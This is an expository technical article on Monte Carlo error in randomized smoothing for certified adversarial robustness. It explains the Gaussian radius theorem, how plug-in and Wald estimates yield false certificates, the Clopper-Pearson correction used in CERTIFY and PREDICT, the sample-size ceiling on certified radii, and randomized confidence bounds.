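# Monte Carlo error in certified smoothing: finite-sample corrections and exact alternatives

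## Smoothed classifiers and the certified radius

Certified smoothing, which most papers call randomized smoothing, proves that no small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. It runs an ordinary model on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and takes a vote. A theorem then converts the winner's share of the vote into a distance within which the winner cannot change. The theorem requires the true probability that the model votes for the winner under noise, which nobody knows how to compute for a neural network. Practitioners estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, counting the model's votes over a finite number of noise draws. The error in this estimate can make the proof false. Some researchers correct for it with statistical bounds, while others choose the noise or the model so that no sampling is necessary.

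### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model err, often too small for a person to notice. The perturbation ball is the set of inputs that an adversary may reach from the clean input x. For images, it usually contains every point within a Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance r of x. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale with a perturbation of length 1.0, which could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

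The ball is defined differently for other kinds of data. For text, the adversary may be allowed only to insert a few tokens. Undoing an insertion takes a deletion, so the ball is not symmetric. The defender sees only the received input, which may already be perturbed, so Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certify over the inverse ball, which contains every clean input that could have been perturbed into the received one. With Euclidean distance, the ball and its inverse are the same.

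Many defences are supported only by the fact that they have survived known attacks. As Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, this means that those attacks failed to find an adversarial example near the tested inputs, but a stronger attack may still find one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts more than a decade in which researchers kept breaking published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

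A robustness certificate is a yes-or-no test that returns "yes" only if it can prove that the prediction is the same at every point of the ball, so no attack within the ball can change the prediction. The test is sound but not necessarily complete, because a "no" can mean either that the input is vulnerable or that the proof was too weak to settle the case.

Even a sound certificate shows only that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. Their example is a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input. Every input gets a certificate, although the classifier is useless. An input that an adversary has already altered can also get a certificate.

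### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, the ordinary model, about which the theory assumes nothing. The noise ε is Gaussian: each coordinate of the input receives an independent normal disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when noise is added to the input:

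$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c].$$

Call the winning class A. Its probability under the noise is the top-class probability $p_A$, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up.

The user picks one σ for all inputs. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p_A$, but it also obscures the image, which lowers $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues (2019) tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a data set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Using the best σ for each radius, they certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Better base classifiers have since raised such figures. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues put a denoiser in front of a vision transformer and certified correct answers for about 48% of their ImageNet images at radius 0.75.

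### The radius theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns class A at every point closer to x than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean zero and standard deviation one, falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which the variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

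With only two classes, $p_B$ equals $1 - p_A$ and the formula shrinks to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This two-class form is also valid with more classes, because the runner-up's probability can't exceed $1 - p_A$. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compare the two forms in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The two-class form never gives a larger radius, and it certifies nothing when $p_A$ is one half or less, even if A is well ahead of every other class. Its advantage is that it requires estimating only one probability.

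With $p_A$ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the two-class radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, enough to cover a change of 16 brightness levels in each of 100 pixels. If the runner-up is known to have a probability of only 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73. The radius is much more sensitive to $p_A$ when $p_A$ is near 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the two-class radius from 0.64 to 1.16, and raising it to 0.999 increases the radius to 1.55.

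### Why the worst classifier is a linear one

The proof assumes only that the base classifier f returns A with probability $p_A$ when the noise is centered at x. For a fixed perturbation δ of length r, it then finds the lowest probability with which any such classifier could return A when the noise is centered at x + δ.

We can treat f as the set of points it labels A. This set must have probability $p_A$ under the Gaussian centered at x, and the worst case is the set with the lowest probability under the Gaussian centered at x + δ. To construct it, we add points in increasing order of the ratio of the second density to the first, until the set's probability under the first Gaussian reaches $p_A$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the most powerful statistical tests, shows that this construction is optimal.

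For two Gaussian clouds of equal width the ratio depends on one thing only, how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The opponent's region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the worst base classifier is linear. For the region to hold a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. Moving the centre of the cloud a distance r towards the boundary leaves a gap of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r$, and the probability of A becomes

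$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as $r < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The two-class radius is thus the distance from x to the boundary of the worst classifier. In the example, a shift of 0.5 can lower the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, and a shift of 0.64 can lower it to one half.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives the runner-up, B, a maximum probability of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. Setting A's minimum probability equal to B's maximum and solving for $r$ gives the full formula.

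Cohen and colleagues also showed that R is the largest radius that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with these values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ for which the smoothed answer changes. A real network is rarely that classifier, so its smoothed answer may well hold some way beyond R, but proving this would require knowing more about f than the two probabilities.

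### The certificate function

The expression $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ is useful apart from the radius. It is the Gaussian case of a certificate function, the formula that turns a probability at the clean input into its worst possible value anywhere in the perturbation ball. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, define the lower version as a minimum over all functions h that have the same smoothed value p at x:

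$$c^{\downarrow}(p, \mathcal{B}) = \min_{h,\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \Pr[h(\tilde{x}+\varepsilon) = 1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[h(x+\varepsilon) = 1] = p.$$

The real model is one of the functions in the search, so its probability cannot fall below the minimum. An upper version $c^{\uparrow}$ uses a maximum instead of a minimum, and in the Gaussian case a plus sign instead of a minus. Both depend only on p, the noise and the ball, not on the model's architecture or the particular image. Other noise distributions have their own certificate functions, and for one kind of uniform noise the function subtracts a fixed amount from p.

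The certificate function also applies to scores. A vote records only which class came first, so, as *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out, a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. One can instead average the confidence over the noise. The Gaussian formula holds unchanged for any score between 0 and 1. For example, with σ = 0.5, if the average score is 0.9 at x, it is still at least 0.61 at a distance of 0.5.

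Salman and colleagues proved this differently, by bounding how steeply a smoothed score can change at a point where its value is p. The steepest case is again the flat boundary, and it follows that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score changes by at most r/σ over a distance r. They also gave a cruder argument that uses one maximum slope for all values of p. It gives similar radii when the two leading classes have similar scores, but because it lacks the curvature of Φ⁻¹ that makes large radii possible, it can never certify more than about 0.63σ, however certain the vote.

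### From an exact theorem to an estimated probability

Everything so far treats $p_A$ as known. For a linear base classifier, $p_A$ follows from the distance between x and the decision boundary, smoothing does not change the classifier's predictions, and R equals that distance exactly. For a neural network, $p_A$ is the fraction of a Gaussian distribution that falls in a region with no usable description, in a space of some 150,000 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues state that exact computation is impossible, so even the prediction g(x) cannot be known with certainty. In the terms of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the theorem is "population-level", meaning that it concerns the true probabilities. Someone has to estimate and bound these before reporting a radius.

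A lower bound on $p_A$ is enough to certify a radius. Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, putting a number smaller than $p_A$ into the formula gives a radius smaller than the true R, and a certificate that holds for the larger ball also holds for the smaller one. If one can show only that $p_A$ is at least 0.88, for example, the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.59 and the certificate is still valid. A lower bound above one half also establishes which class is most probable. An overestimate of $p_A$ gives a radius larger than R, so the certificate may be invalid. The full formula also includes $p_B$, which requires an upper bound instead.

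The bound must also apply to the probability over all noise draws, because that is the probability the proof controls. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) describes a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs before the vote. If 90% of the survivors get the label A, the probability that a noisy input survives and gets the label A is only 0.09. The 90% share among survivors therefore does not justify a radius of 0.64.

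Sampling gives a weaker kind of lower bound on $p_A$, called a confidence bound, which holds except with a small chosen probability α, the failure probability. To compute it, one runs f on n noisy copies of x, counts how often it returns A, and reports a number somewhat below the observed frequency. CERTIFY, the standard algorithm from Cohen and colleagues, works this way, usually with α = 0.001.

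The true $p_A$ is fixed, but the bound on it varies with the noise draws. A finished certificate is either true or false, and α limits how often the procedure produces false ones. The probability that a confidence interval contains the true value is its interval coverage, which Delattre and colleagues require to be at least 1 − α. This is different from set coverage, which is the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. Prediction sets are sets of labels built to achieve a chosen set coverage.

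A guarantee often rests on several bounds at once, such as one for each class. By the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Ten bounds that each fail with probability at most 0.0001 are therefore all correct with probability at least 0.999. The rule does not assume independence, which matters because estimates for different classes usually come from the same noise draws. However, it makes each bound more conservative. For example, splitting a total α of 0.001 equally among the 1,000 ImageNet classes allows each bound a failure probability of one in a million.

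## How sampling error can produce a false certificate

The simplest way to compute a radius from noise samples is to substitute the observed frequency of the leading class, $\hat p$, for $p_A$ in the formula. This plug-in estimate approaches $p_A$ as the number of samples n grows, but for any finite n it can exceed $p_A$, and the computed radius then exceeds R.

Overestimating $p_A$ may leave the certificate true for a real network, but it always makes the certificate false for a linear base classifier, and one can't tell from the votes which case applies. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore takes the failure probability α to be the probability of overestimating $p_A$, whether or not the overestimate makes the certificate false.

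### A majority that does not exist

Suppose that under noise f returns class A with probability 0.49 and class B with probability 0.51. The smoothed classifier then returns B. In 100 noise samples, the number of votes for A has a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 5, so A gets 51 or more votes in about 38% of runs. In those runs, the plug-in procedure returns A with a positive radius, for example 0.13σ if A gets 55 votes. This certificate is wrong even at the unperturbed input.

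Most of the runs that B wins also produce a false certificate, because the certified radius is too large. The true radius for B is σΦ⁻¹(0.51), or 0.025σ, but 52 votes give 0.05σ, and B gets 52 or more votes in about 46% of runs. In total, about 84% of runs produce a certificate that the true probabilities don't support.

With a third class, A can be the most likely class even when $p_A$ is below one half, for example when $p_A$ = 0.49 and $p_B$ = 0.48. The two-class formula certifies nothing in this case, and the full formula certifies a radius of only 0.0125σ. But in 38% of runs A gets more than half of the samples, and the two-class formula then reports a radius at least twice as large as the full formula's 0.0125σ.

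Inputs without a clear majority are common enough to matter. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) singles out inputs whose lower bound on $p_A$ falls between 0.5 and 0.75, because small errors there can decide whether an input gets a certificate at all. With 10,000 noise samples per input, 17% of test images fell in this range on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the shares were 20% and 21%.

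### A unanimous vote

Suppose f returns A on all 1,000 noisy copies. The plug-in estimate is then 1, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, and the formula certifies A against perturbations of every size. As Cohen and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise can reach any point in the input space, so $p_A$ equals 1 only if f returns A on almost every possible input. If the smoothed classifier gives a different answer for any other image, the infinite radius is false.

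A thousand matching votes can occur even when $p_A$ is below 1. If $p_A$ is 0.9931, the true radius is 2.46σ and the chance of a unanimous vote is $0.9931^{1000}$, or about one in a thousand. That is also the usual failure probability, so 1,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 2.46σ at that level. Plug-in errors can be much more common than this. If $p_A$ is 0.999, the true radius is 3.09σ, but the vote is unanimous in 37% of runs, and the plug-in radius is then infinite.

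### How sensitive the radius is to the probability

The two examples are extremes of one relationship. Let z = Φ⁻¹(p), so that Φ(z) = p. Differentiating both sides with respect to p gives φ(z) · dz/dp = 1, where φ is the Gaussian density, the height of the bell curve. The two-class radius is σz, so

$$\frac{dR}{dp} = \frac{\sigma}{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)}.$$

The normal density is low in the tail, so a small change in p there produces a large change in the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). The slope of the radius with respect to p is about 2.5σ at p = 0.5, 37.5σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999.

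There is an effect in the other direction, because the observed frequency is itself more accurate near 1. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which shrinks as p approaches 1. Multiplying it by the slope gives the typical error in the radius, shown here for 1,000 noise samples:

| True p_A | True radius | Slope dR/dp | Typical error in the frequency | Typical error in the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
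| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ | 0.016 | 0.04σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 0.009 | 0.05σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ | 0.003 | 0.12σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 0.001 | 0.30σ |

From the first row to the last, the error in the frequency falls about sixteenfold, but the slope increases so much that the error in the radius still grows more than sevenfold. Small errors in the probability therefore change the radius most where the certified radius is largest.

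The last row is only a rough guide because the slope changes a lot within the range of the error. At $p_A$ = 0.999, an average of one vote in 1,000 goes to another class. If exactly one does, the plug-in radius is the correct 3.09σ. With two such votes it drops to 2.88σ, and with none it is infinite.

Delattre and colleagues contrast the smoothing radius with an older type of bound that grows only linearly with the top-class probability, so an error of 0.001 in that probability changes the bound by the same amount everywhere. The curvature of Φ⁻¹ makes large smoothing certificates possible but also magnifies errors in $\hat p$.

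### Unsafe, wasteful and misnamed

Overestimating $p_A$ is unsafe because it can produce a false certificate. Underestimating it only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary or leads to abstention. If $p_A$ is 0.999 and the estimate is 0.998, the radius is 0.21σ shorter than it could have been. If the estimate is at or below one half, the method abstains and issues no certificate. Voráček treats a wrong claim of robustness as a type-1 error and a wrong denial as a type-2 error. The customary settings fix the type-1 error rate at 0.001, and the type-2 rate then depends on the number of samples.

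Because of this asymmetry, average error is a poor measure of safety. An estimator that is right on average still overestimates the radius on many inputs, and a radius that is too short on one image doesn't make up for one that is too long on another. The learned radius predictor in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) overestimated the radius on about a fifth of test inputs, which matters whatever its average accuracy.

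Naming the wrong top class, meaning a class other than the smoothed classifier's answer, is a different kind of mistake. In the first example, the procedure reported A although the smoothed classifier's answer was B. This is a mistake even if the true label is A, in which case the false certificate counts as a success in a table of certified accuracy.

Using the same votes to pick the top class and to estimate its probability also biases the estimate upwards. Suppose that two classes are exactly tied at 0.5, so the true radius is zero. In 92% of runs of 100 samples, one class gets more than half of the votes, because an exact 50–50 split is rare. The winner's share averages about 0.54, above its true probability of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues note that naming the class and bounding the probabilities together "requires some care".

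### Validity in the limit and validity at a given n

In the first example, taking more samples makes a false majority much less likely. When A's true probability is 0.49, the chance of a false majority falls from 38% at 100 samples to 25% at 1,000 and 2% at 10,000. But a large n does not remove the need for a correction in general.

How many samples are enough depends on the unknown probability. If A's true probability is 0.499 instead of 0.49, 10,000 samples give a false majority 42% of the time. With a million samples, the same happens at 0.4999, and for every n there are probabilities just below 1/2 that cause this problem. The reported radius is even less reliable, because for most values of $p_A$ the observed frequency exceeds $p_A$ in roughly half of all runs, however large n is. Increasing n only makes the overestimates smaller.

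Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, define the relevant kinds of guarantee for confidence sets in general. Applied to a lower bound $L_n$ computed from n noise samples, the weakest kind, pointwise asymptotic validity, is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; \Pr\left[L_n \le p\right] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for each fixed } p.$$

Non-asymptotic, or finite-sample, validity is

$$\Pr\left[L_n \le p\right] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1 \text{ and every } p.$$

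Under the first condition, the necessary sample size can vary with p and be arbitrarily large. An intermediate condition, uniform asymptotic validity, takes the worst p at each n and then lets n grow. This rules out bad values of p that change with n, but gives no guarantee at any particular n.

The textbook margin of error, known as the Wald interval, shows how much the difference matters. It treats the vote count as approximately normal and sets the lower bound at

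$$\hat p - z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is Φ⁻¹(1 − α). By the central limit theorem, this bound satisfies the first condition for every p strictly between 0 and 1. But when all the votes agree, $\hat p$ is 1 and the margin is zero. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out that the interval has then shrunk to a single point, which makes no sense for a finite sample. For smoothing, it means that the "corrected" radius is still infinite.

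This failure can be frequent. If $p_A$ is 0.999 and n is 100, the vote is unanimous in 90% of runs, so the bound fails at least 90% of the time, whatever α the user chose. Raising n to 100,000 doesn't remove the problem, because a $p_A$ of 0.999999 then gives the same 90%. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) also reports that the actual coverage of nominal 95% Wald intervals with n = 100 approaches zero for probabilities near 0 or 1. In smoothing, probabilities near 1 produce the large certificates.

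Econometricians face the same problem. *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) develops tests of whether several effects have the same sign, and requires the tests to be uniformly valid because pointwise valid tests can have substantial errors even in large samples.

A robustness certificate is a worst-case claim about one input, based on the samples drawn. It has to hold whatever the input's $p_A$ is, even if an adversary chose the input because its $p_A$ makes a false certificate more likely. Only the finite-sample condition covers every value of $p_A$.

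A bound that meets that condition and is computed from the votes alone must stay too cautious for some values of p, however many samples are drawn. Derumigny and colleagues prove that no confidence set for the probability of a yes-or-no event can be valid at every n and also have coverage that approaches exactly 1 − α uniformly over all probabilities. This excess caution seems a modest drawback compared with a bound that fails 90% of the time.

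### Why attacks don't reveal the gap

Adversarial attacks can fail to expose a false certificate. If a plug-in radius is 5% too long, a real network's smoothed answer may still hold throughout the extra 5%, leaving no adversarial example to find. The attack then fails because this particular network happens to be robust there, which the certificate did not establish.

An attack test also uses a finite sample, so, as with a unanimous vote, seeing no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose an attack on 500 certified images breaks none of the certificates. Even if the attack exposes every false certificate, the false-certificate rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, six times the usual α of 0.001. The result also may not hold for inputs unlike the test images, and an adversary is free to look for such inputs.

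The first method for making prediction sets robust through smoothing used uncorrected estimates. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, judged its certificate invalid "despite empirically working well". Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested uncorrected sets with 10,000 noise samples per input against a gradient-based attack, and coverage stayed above its target. They still describe such sets as "only asymptotically valid" and add a finite-sample correction to make the certificate valid.

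## The standard correction with a binomial lower confidence bound

Cohen and colleagues published CERTIFY with the radius theorem in 2019. CERTIFY corrects for Monte Carlo error with a lower confidence bound computed from the binomial distribution, and most later work on smoothing has kept this correction. Cohen and colleagues also published PREDICT, which takes less computation and returns the smoothed classifier's answer without a radius.

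### The steps of CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes a base classifier f, a noise level σ, an input x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and a failure probability α.

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and note which class gets the most votes. This is the candidate class.
2. Set those votes aside. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. From k, n and α, compute a lower bound L that exceeds the candidate's true probability with probability at most α.
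4. If L is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

In 2019 the settings were n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so certifying 50,000 would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE*.

Step 4 uses the two-class radius. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the probability not given to the candidate usually goes to one runner-up, so they saw little need to bound the runner-up's probability separately, which would use part of α.

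### Inverting the binomial tail

Each fresh noise sample returns the candidate with the same unknown probability p, and the person certifying the model draws the noise and can make the draws independent. The count k therefore follows a binomial distribution exactly, whereas elsewhere in applied statistics the assumed distribution is often only an approximation.

The bound in step 3 comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Suppose k of the n samples voted for the candidate. If p were very small, a count of k or more would be very unlikely. The probability of such a count rises steadily with p, and L is the value of p at which it reaches α:

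$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,L)\ge k]=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}L^{j}(1-L)^{n-j}=\alpha.$$

When k is 0, L is 0.

For any true p, L exceeds p only when the observed count is so high that, under p, a count at least that high has probability below α. Such counts form the upper tail of the distribution, and their total probability is below α. L therefore exceeds p with probability below α at every n, a finite-sample guarantee that the Wald interval lacks.

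No one has to solve the equation by trial and error. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of them below p has the same binomial distribution as the vote count, and at least k of them fall below p exactly when the k-th smallest does. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so the binomial tail equals the cumulative probability of that beta distribution at p. Hence

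$$L=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\;k,\;n-k+1),$$

the point below which the beta variable falls with probability α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives this formula as the common choice.

The Python routine that Cohen and colleagues used returns a two-sided interval and splits the permitted error equally between its ends. They keep only the lower end, so they pass 2α to the routine. Passing α instead is safe but makes every radius a little shorter than necessary.

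### At least 66 votes in 100

CERTIFY returns a radius only if L is above one half. Because the tail probability rises with p, L is above one half exactly when a fair coin would produce k or more heads in n tosses with probability below α. In 100 tosses, the probability is 0.00176 for 65 or more heads and 0.00090 for 66 or more. With α = 0.001, the candidate therefore needs at least 66 votes out of 100.

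Even with 66 of 100 votes, L is only about 0.502 and the radius about 0.004σ, while the plug-in radius would be 0.41σ. With 90 votes, L is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.76σ instead of 1.28σ. The gap shrinks with more samples. If the candidate gets 90% of 100,000 votes, the radius is 1.26σ. The share of votes needed for any certificate also falls, to about 55% at n = 1,000 and 50.5% at n = 100,000.

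On the earlier input, where f returns A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51, the plug-in procedure certified A in 38% of runs of 100 samples. CERTIFY with n = 100 does so in fewer than 0.1% of runs. It almost never certifies B either, so it almost always abstains on this input.

### Why the candidate needs fresh votes

The proof of the bound assumes that the candidate was fixed before counting began. Reusing the votes that chose it would bias the count upwards, as in the tied example of Section 2. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, call this the "winner's curse" and give the example of an opinion poll, which probably overstates the leader's support.

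When two classes are tied at 0.5, a candidate fixed in advance is falsely certified if it gets 66 or more of 100 votes, which happens with probability 0.0009, within the permitted 0.001. Choosing the class that leads in those same 100 votes as the candidate doubles the probability to 0.0018, because a false certificate then results if either class reaches 66.

With a separate first batch, one can treat the candidate as fixed and apply the binomial bound to the second batch without adjustment. The first batch may pick the wrong class, but this requires no correction to α. A class that is not the most likely one has probability at most one half, so L can exceed one half only if the bound fails, which happens with probability at most α.

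A wrong pick leads to an abstention instead. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, CERTIFY picks A from a first batch of 100 samples in about 42% of runs, and then nearly always abstains, however large n is. Cohen and colleagues could keep n₀ small because f usually returns the same class for most of the noisy samples.

A single batch of samples can be used both to select a label and to bound its probability if the correction accounts for the selection. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* uses two batches in its main algorithm and notes that a single-batch version has to bound every label's probability before selecting one.

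### What the 99.9% refers to

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, then the smoothed classifier g returns that class at every point less than R away from x. An abstention counts as a success because there is then no claim that could be false.

With α = 0.001, the 99.9% confidence level is a success rate over repeated runs on one fixed input, each with new noise. Clopper and Pearson likewise defined their confidence coefficient as the percentage of repeated samples in which the statement about the proportion is correct.

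The guarantee limits how often CERTIFY issues a false certificate across all runs, including those in which it abstains, but doesn't give the probability that a certificate already issued is true. For example, an input with two classes tied at 0.5 has a true radius of zero. With n = 100, CERTIFY abstains in 99.91% of runs on this input and issues a certificate in 0.09%, so the guarantee holds even though every certificate issued is false. Voráček likewise warns that a confidence interval guarantees nothing after the fact about an individual estimate.

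The certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius if the bound holds and guarantees nothing if it fails, so the 99.9% figure is not the share of perturbations that g resists. The figure also applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates can grow with the size of the test set.

### PREDICT

A deployed classifier often has to return only a class, without a radius, and this takes far fewer samples. PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. If these classes were equally likely, each vote for one of them would be a fair coin toss. PREDICT therefore computes a two-sided p-value, the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly in either direction. It returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. The probability that it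 returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

PREDICT uses the same votes to choose the leading class and to test it, and its two-sided test corrects for this. If two classes are tied, either could come out ahead, so a one-sided test would err twice as often as intended. Hung and Fithian proved that no further correction is necessary for any number of classes above two. A one-sided test would be enough if it used a fresh batch of votes.

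Hung and Fithian analyzed a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 caucus, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214, and eleven other options each had fewer. The p-value for Trump's 276 of the top two's 490 votes is 0.006, so his lead is significant at the 0.05 level they used. PREDICT would have abstained at α = 0.001. CERTIFY would abstain at either level, because Trump has only 31% of the total. PREDICT can therefore name a winner that has no majority. When only two classes get votes, PREDICT is slightly stricter than CERTIFY and requires 67 votes out of 100 instead of 66 at α = 0.001.

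On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues reported these results in 2019:

| Noise samples | Abstained | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% | 30% |

Nearly all the wrong answers are errors of g rather than sampling errors. PREDICT disagreed with g(x), taken as the top class among 100,000 samples, on 0% of images after rounding, at every sample size. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 required a hundred times the computation and reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones. A prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

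These abstention rates are for ordinary images, and an adversary can raise them. In Section 1's example, with $p_A$ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation just short of the certified radius of 0.64 may leave A with barely more than half of the votes. The certificate still holds because g still returns A, but PREDICT will almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius where the top class keeps some margin over the others. In this example, a radius of 0.51 would guarantee A at least 60% of the votes on average.

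### The ceiling on the radius

When all n samples agree, only the last term of the binomial sum remains and the equation for L becomes Lⁿ = α. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

It applies even to a base classifier that returns the same class for every possible input, whose true radius is infinite. For α = 0.001:

| Noise samples n | Largest possible L | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
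|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in n raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimated that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but by their formula it takes about 218,000. Increasing the allowed failure probability α tenfold also helps little, raising the ceiling at n = 100,000 only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

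The ceiling explains why published certified-accuracy curves slope down gently and then drop straight to zero. These curves show, for each radius r, the share of test images that the method classifies correctly and certifies to at least r. In the 2019 ImageNet results for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0, which is above the ceiling of 1.91 for that σ.

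All images with a unanimous vote get the same radius, whether their true $p_A$ is 0.9999 or 0.9999999. At n = 100,000, a single dissenting vote lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. The certified accuracy curve is therefore flat between those two values and drops to zero at 3.81σ, the radius of every unanimous image. The zero certified accuracy at radius 2.0 results from the choice of n, α and σ and is not evidence that the network is vulnerable there. With σ = 1, which doubles the maximum radius, the same experiment certified 19% of images at radius 2.0.

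### Unused error and the randomised bound

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), it is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage can't fall below the stated level. But the coverage is usually above that level, which makes the lower confidence bound smaller than necessary.

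The cause is that votes come in whole numbers. A count out of n has only n + 1 possible values, so L does too, and the probability of overestimating p can equal α for at most n + 1 values of p. Voráček gives an example with n = 2 and α = 0.05, where the bound is 0 for no votes, 0.025 for one and 0.224 for two. If p is just below 0.224, the bound is too high only when the count is two, which happens 5% of the time, as intended. If p is 0.1, this happens only 1% of the time. If p is above 0.224, the bound is never too high, so coverage is 100% instead of 95%.

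The same thing happens in smoothing whenever $p_A$ is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is 0.933 when n is 100. L can't exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the permitted 0.1% of failures never occurs. The bound is most conservative for the inputs that should get the largest radii.

Voráček's remedy is to add a random number. Let W be uniform between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the votes. The randomised lower bound for a count k is

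$$L_W=\inf\{\,p:\;\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)>k]+W\,\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)=k]>\alpha\,\}.$$

At W = 1 this is the ordinary bound for k votes, and as W falls towards 0 it rises towards the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. Voráček proves that this random interpolation between whole counts makes the probability of overestimating p exactly α for every p. With two votes and p = 0.5, for example, both votes agree with probability 0.25, and the bound is then $\sqrt{0.05/W}$, which exceeds 0.5 when W is below 0.2. The bound therefore overestimates p with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

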